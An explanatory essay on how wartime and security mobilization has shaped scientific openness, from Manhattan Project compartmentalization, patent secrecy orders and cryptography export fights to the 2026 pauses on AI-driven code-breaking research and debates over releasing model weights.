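Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules on his first day back in office, according to China's state broadcaster CGTN (2026). In June 2026, he set up a voluntary review along with a clearinghouse that the National Security Agency helps run. Government and industry use the clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws that could be attacked, but it does not check whether the AI models themselves are safe.

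According to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), a blog post by a writer on AI governance, White House officials went over the details of the testing with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early August. The threshold for which models the testing covers is classified, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has skipped a test it should have taken.

The new testing window, the Accord and the filter that Anthropic added after the suspension of Fable 5 suggest that safety practice has become stricter, although the filter resulted from a sudden order rather than the testing program. Other changes suggest looser practice, since reporting went from mandatory to voluntary and the Pentagon penalized a developer for its limits. The outside audits could provide better evidence, but the companies have set no date for finishing them.

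## What has mobilization done to scientific openness?

Governments that mobilize a technology usually restrict what scientists can say about it, and the restrictions often slow their own researchers as well as the enemy's. The harm has varied widely. Physicists who held back papers on uranium in 1940 lost very little, but some American companies that received secrecy orders on their inventions during World War II were still avoiding those fields in 1960. In computing and electronics, the US military often paid for research and let others use the results, and both fields advanced quickly.

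### The physicists' silence

In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on uranium fission because he feared a German bomb. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused, and in April it reported that each fission released several neutrons, which made a chain reaction look possible. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about nuclear explosives.

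A year later, in April 1940, the US National Research Council set up a committee that persuaded most scientists to withhold papers on sensitive subjects, especially fission, according to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Scientists could still share results privately with colleagues, so the research suffered little.

Withholding results may have damaged the German program. Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University found that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor, and Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested less pure graphite and got a discouraging result. The Germans relied instead on heavy water, which came mainly from one Norwegian plant that the Allies attacked repeatedly. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, because some German scientists suspected that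 impurities had affected Bothe's result, and the army thought purer graphite would cost too much.

A halt in publication can also reveal secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading American fission researchers had stopped publishing in journals. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

### Szilard against Groves

Government rules soon went much further. In June 1940 the federal committee that took over uranium research adopted the military's security regulations, including strict compartmentalization. Szilard told senators in December 1945 that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by a year or more. He thought scientists had been slow to see that a uranium-235 bomb was practical because different groups held the relevant facts and could not compare them.

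Szilard was not a neutral witness. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, part of an Energy Department history, describes him as something of a pariah at the Chicago laboratory, and General Groves thought him a troublemaker or possibly an enemy agent. His estimate is also probably too high. The project moved slowly in 1940 and 1941 largely because the government spent little on it, and in 1945 factory output determined when the first bombs were ready. Freer discussion could have led to an earlier decision to build the factories, but nobody can say how much earlier.

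In his 1962 memoir, Groves defended compartmentalization, the rule that each person should know everything needed for the job and nothing else. He thought it made people more efficient because they would "stick to their knitting". The rule was reasonable for most of the tens of thousands of people who ran machinery or poured concrete, but it suited scientists less well. Edward Condon, the associate director of Los Alamos, resigned after about six weeks in 1943, partly over the security rules.

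J. Robert Oppenheimer got Groves to accept a compromise in which Los Alamos was closed to the outside world but its scientists could discuss the whole problem at a weekly meeting. Richard Feynman recalled that the young soldiers who ran the laboratory's calculating machines solved three problems in nine months, then nine in three months after Oppenheimer got permission to tell them what the numbers were for. Motivation explains only part of this ninefold increase, since the soldiers also worked out how to run several problems at once. But Feynman thought they had come up with better methods because they finally understood the work.

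This openness also helped the Soviet Union. The Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs could describe the whole plutonium bomb because he worked in the laboratory's theoretical division. David Greenglass, a machinist and fellow spy, could offer little more than rough sketches of parts he had seen. If Groves had divided the theorists as strictly as the factory workers, Fuchs would have had less to pass on, but the bomb might have taken longer. In a war with Germany, saving a few months may have been worth the leak. A government trying to preserve a long lead would have more reason to prefer Groves's approach.

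Six days after Hiroshima, the U.S. Army also released an official but incomplete account of the bomb project, Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, partly to set limits on what scientists could discuss. The Soviet Union soon printed a translation for its own engineers.

### Inventions under secrecy orders

During World War II, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, barring the inventors from disclosing their inventions or seeking patents abroad. The government lifted the orders together at the end of the war. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) uses them to measure how secrecy affects invention. In separate work with Bhaven Sampat, Gross found that wartime research contracts led to decades of growth in patenting.

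Companies that received many orders moved their patenting to other fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Some stopped patenting altogether for a time. According to Gross, this was particularly true of firms outside the wartime research effort. That helps reconcile his two studies, because firms with government contracts got money and a customer along with the secrecy, while outsiders got only the restrictions.

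The secrecy orders also blocked sales of the inventions for a time and held back later work that might have built on them. ITIF's *Secret Patents Filed in 1945 Were Cited 15 Percent More* (2019) takes its figure from an early draft of Gross's study, which compared secret patents filed in 1945 with those filed in 1940. The 1940 inventions had stayed hidden for up to five years, and the 1945 inventions for only months.

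These estimates do not measure the overall loss to the country. A company that moves from radio to plastics may invent just as much as before, and another may keep inventing in the restricted field without filing patents. The orders also seem to have worked, since Gross found they kept sensitive technology out of public view.

### Secret from birth

Officials normally have to decide that a document is secret, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 automatically restricted all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power, until the government released them. The law applied to private citizens' ideas as well as government work, so lawyers later described such data as "born secret".

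TIME's *All Over Again* reported that senators drafting the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 agreed the country should keep the secret of the bomb "even though scientists insisted there was no secret to guard". The law also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, which had sent scientists to the Manhattan Project. By then Klaus Fuchs had already given the Soviet Union the plutonium bomb design, so the law kept nuclear information from an ally more effectively than from the main rival.

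Secrecy probably slowed civilian nuclear power too. Companies could not see most of the relevant research until Congress loosened the law in 1954. They could not own reactors before then either, so the effect of secrecy cannot be separated from the effect of the government's monopoly. Cheap coal may have slowed nuclear power more than either did.

*Restricted Data* (2021), Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, describes a system that scientists and officials argued over from the start. The system was tested in court in 1979, when a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, had worked out the design from public sources and interviews, without access to secret files. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on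 whether an idea can be legally secret from the moment someone thinks of it.

### Research the military left open

In June 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann drafted a design for EDVAC, the computer the Army had ordered to follow ENIAC. The design kept instructions in the same memory as data, as nearly all computers have done since. Herman Goldstine, the Army officer who oversaw the project, sent the unfinished draft to colleagues, and copies soon spread. Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge University borrowed a copy for one night in 1946, then attended a course on the new machines in Philadelphia that summer. His computer, EDSAC, was running in May 1949, about two years before EDVAC was in regular use.

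In 1947 Army lawyers concluded that the draft counted as a publication, so ENIAC's designers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, could no longer patent the ideas in it. But this openness let several teams build computers at once, and some finished before the team that had started the work.

Bell Labs spread the transistor more deliberately. It showed the device to military officers shortly before announcing it in 1948, and they chose not to classify it. Over nine days in April 1952, Bell taught engineers from about 40 companies how to make transistors. Each company had paid $25,000 in advance royalties. One of them, Texas Instruments, sold the first silicon transistor two years later. AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, was facing an antitrust lawsuit and had its own reasons to share the technology, but the armed services also gained, because they wanted many suppliers.

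The idea of the integrated circuit was public before anyone could build one. Slomovic credits the idea to G. W. A. Dummer of Britain's Royal Radar Establishment, who in 1952 described electronic equipment as a solid block with no connecting wires. His proposal interested scientists around the world, and six years later Jack Kilby demonstrated the first integrated circuit at Texas Instruments.

ARPA, as DARPA was then called, followed a similar approach in computer science from the early 1960s. It paid universities for long-term, mostly unclassified research, and the researchers published their work. The designers of its computer network, which grew into the internet, circulated their technical standards to anyone who wanted them. The agency later paid for a version of the internet software that the University of California, Berkeley, distributed cheaply with its operating system, so companies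 could build compatible products without asking a rival for permission.

None of these cases has a controlled comparison, and fields already moving fast may attract open research. Foreign competitors also benefited. A small Japanese company, later called Sony, licensed the transistor in the early 1950s and became a leading maker of portable radios. Still, the military got much better computers and electronics than its own laboratories were producing.

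### Recipes and research

By the early 1980s the Pentagon worried that the Soviet Union was collecting American research from journals and conferences. In August 1982 it had about 100 papers withdrawn from an optics meeting in San Diego. It also wanted to protect VHSIC, its program for advanced military chips.

The Defense Science Board's *Report of the Task Force on Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1982), from a group chaired by future defense secretary William Perry, warned that treating all such chip technology as classified would "hamstring our own efficiency". The board argued that companies already protected their trade secrets and that university researchers would leave if the government classified their work. It attributed America's lead over the Soviet Union, where research was highly compartmented, partly to the free flow of information.

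The board proposed sorting contracts in advance. Projects likely to produce "recipes", meaning hardware or software that improved how engineers design and make chips, would face export controls, and the rest would not. The board admitted that this carried some risk. It also supported the program, which it called the Pentagon's highest technology priority. The controls that did apply still deterred Intel and Advanced Micro Devices.

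President Reagan adopted a similar principle for science in general in September 1985, and later administrations kept it. His directive, NSDD-189, said the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the directive says the government should classify the work, which at least forces officials to decide before the research starts. It defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to proprietary research. The directive therefore protects a university's AI papers but offers little protection to a company that keeps its methods secret.

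### Fifty years of arguments over codes

The National Security Agency (NSA) makes and breaks codes for the United States. It had little competition until the 1970s, when academics and companies began doing cryptography in public, starting with the public-key methods that Britain's GCHQ had already discovered in secret.

In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that publishing on cryptography might break arms export law. Martin Hellman of Stanford still spoke at a conference that autumn. The next year George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, tried to patent a cipher device and received a secrecy order, which the government withdrew within months after a public outcry. In 1981 the two sides settled on a voluntary system in which researchers could send papers to the NSA before publishing.

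The NSA sometimes kept cryptographic research secret for many years. By 1974, IBM researchers knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and designed the government's new encryption standard to withstand it. The NSA asked them to keep the method secret. Two Israeli academics published it around 1990. In the intervening 16 years, designers who didn't know about the method had built ciphers that it could break. The secrecy preserved a tool for American codebreakers but left users of those ciphers unknowingly vulnerable.

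In the 1990s the government tried to limit encryption itself. Software companies generally could not export products with keys longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try:

number of possible keys = 2^(key length in bits)

The 40-bit encryption keys that US rules generally allowed for export have about a trillion possible values, and in 1997 a Berkeley graduate student cracked one in three and a half hours. The 128-bit keys that Americans could use at home have about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. The government dropped most of its export controls on encryption by 2000, after court challenges and pressure from industry. But in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export keys, which let attackers force modern browsers to use them.

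The argument returned in 2026 because AI models became good at finding weaknesses. At first the companies published what they found. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at this, because the world was choosing new encryption standards to resist quantum computers and attacks would show which ones to trust.

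The later findings were more serious:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| October | Anthropic reportedly puts its AI cryptography research on hold. |
| November | Google reportedly does the same. |
| November 30 | Anthropic publishes new results on lattices, the mathematics behind one type of quantum-resistant encryption. |
| December 2 | The NSA urges national security agencies and their suppliers to replace vulnerable encryption sooner. |
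| December 3 | *The New York Times* reports that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause. |
| December 5 | OpenAI and Anthropic issue a joint statement. |

The October and November dates come from unnamed sources in a Reuters report, which The Jerusalem Post published as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) does not mention a pause. The companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and reported them to the government. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They see no immediate threat from the weaknesses, which do not affect the government's new quantum-resistant standards.

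*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work. Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and give the agency a first look at important findings. Nobody has said who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government should decide who sees what.

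Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, accepts part of this. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure of attacks on systems in use, so that people have time to respond. But she opposes slowing the research, because cryptography is trustworthy only after many people have tried to break it, and no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

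A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows what delay can buy. Data are at risk if:

years they must stay secret + years needed to replace the encryption > years until someone can break it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that medical records must stay secret for five years, hospitals need three years to switch to new encryption, and a rival could break the old encryption in six. The rival could copy records sent just before the switch, in year three, and read them in year six, two years too early. A pause that delayed the rival by two years would prevent this, as would finishing the switch in one year. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to switch their own systems sooner, and have moved the date from several years away to the first half of 2027.

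This is the strongest case for secrecy in the record. Defenders can replace the old encryption without knowing how to break it, while an attacker needs the method, so the NSA's warning gives defenders what they need most. But a pause by three American companies only keeps the method from attackers until someone else makes the same discovery. The best models whose weights anyone can download trail the leading private ones by months, though the delay could be longer if the attack needs enormous computing power as well as a capable model.

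### What closure would cost AI

AI would lose less from a ban on publishing now than physics would have in 1940. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, but when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, data and training methods. Developers now learn from one another mostly by hiring each other's employees, reading work published by academics and makers of downloadable models, and studying competitors' products. Security rules would slow AI progress much more if they also blocked these routes.

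To see why, suppose four developers each find one useful training method a month, and every method is different. These numbers are invented. Each developer has its own 24 methods after two years, plus whatever has reached it from the other three:

| Time for a method to reach the other developers | Methods each one knows after two years |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 96 |
| 6 months | 78 |
| 12 months | 60 |
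| Never | 24 |

A longer delay leaves each developer a fixed number of methods behind, but once the first ones arrive, the developer still gains four a month. If methods never leak, the developer gains only one a month. The real difference would be smaller because developers often find the same methods independently. On this reasoning, rules that slow the spread of ideas would set AI back by a fixed amount, while rules that stop it would slow progress for as long as they lasted.

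A single consolidated project could avoid the problem by sharing everything internally and hiding it from everyone else, as Los Alamos did. But each person who knows everything could be a spy like Klaus Fuchs. Smaller compartments would limit the damage from a spy, but they would bring back the delays that Szilard complained about.

Secrecy is also spreading to what the government knows about AI models. According to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), the June 2026 order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments of models with developers and researchers. The letter argues that open findings help the whole field. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Outsiders cannot judge whether those decisions were sensible. Restrictions can also limit the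 government's own access. In June, Defense One (2026) reported that the NSA's security-testing teams had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos because their permission came through a program for selected partners.

Downloadable models are the hardest case. Once a developer releases the weights, no one can recall them, and users can strip out the safeguards, so a security agency has good reason to keep the most dangerous models closed. But university researchers depend on downloadable models because they can inspect and modify them, and small companies use them to avoid paying a large developer. Many of the best are Chinese, so an American ban on releasing weights would stop new American releases and leave the Chinese models available. The ban would restrict access to a particular capability only for the months until a foreign developer released a model that had it.
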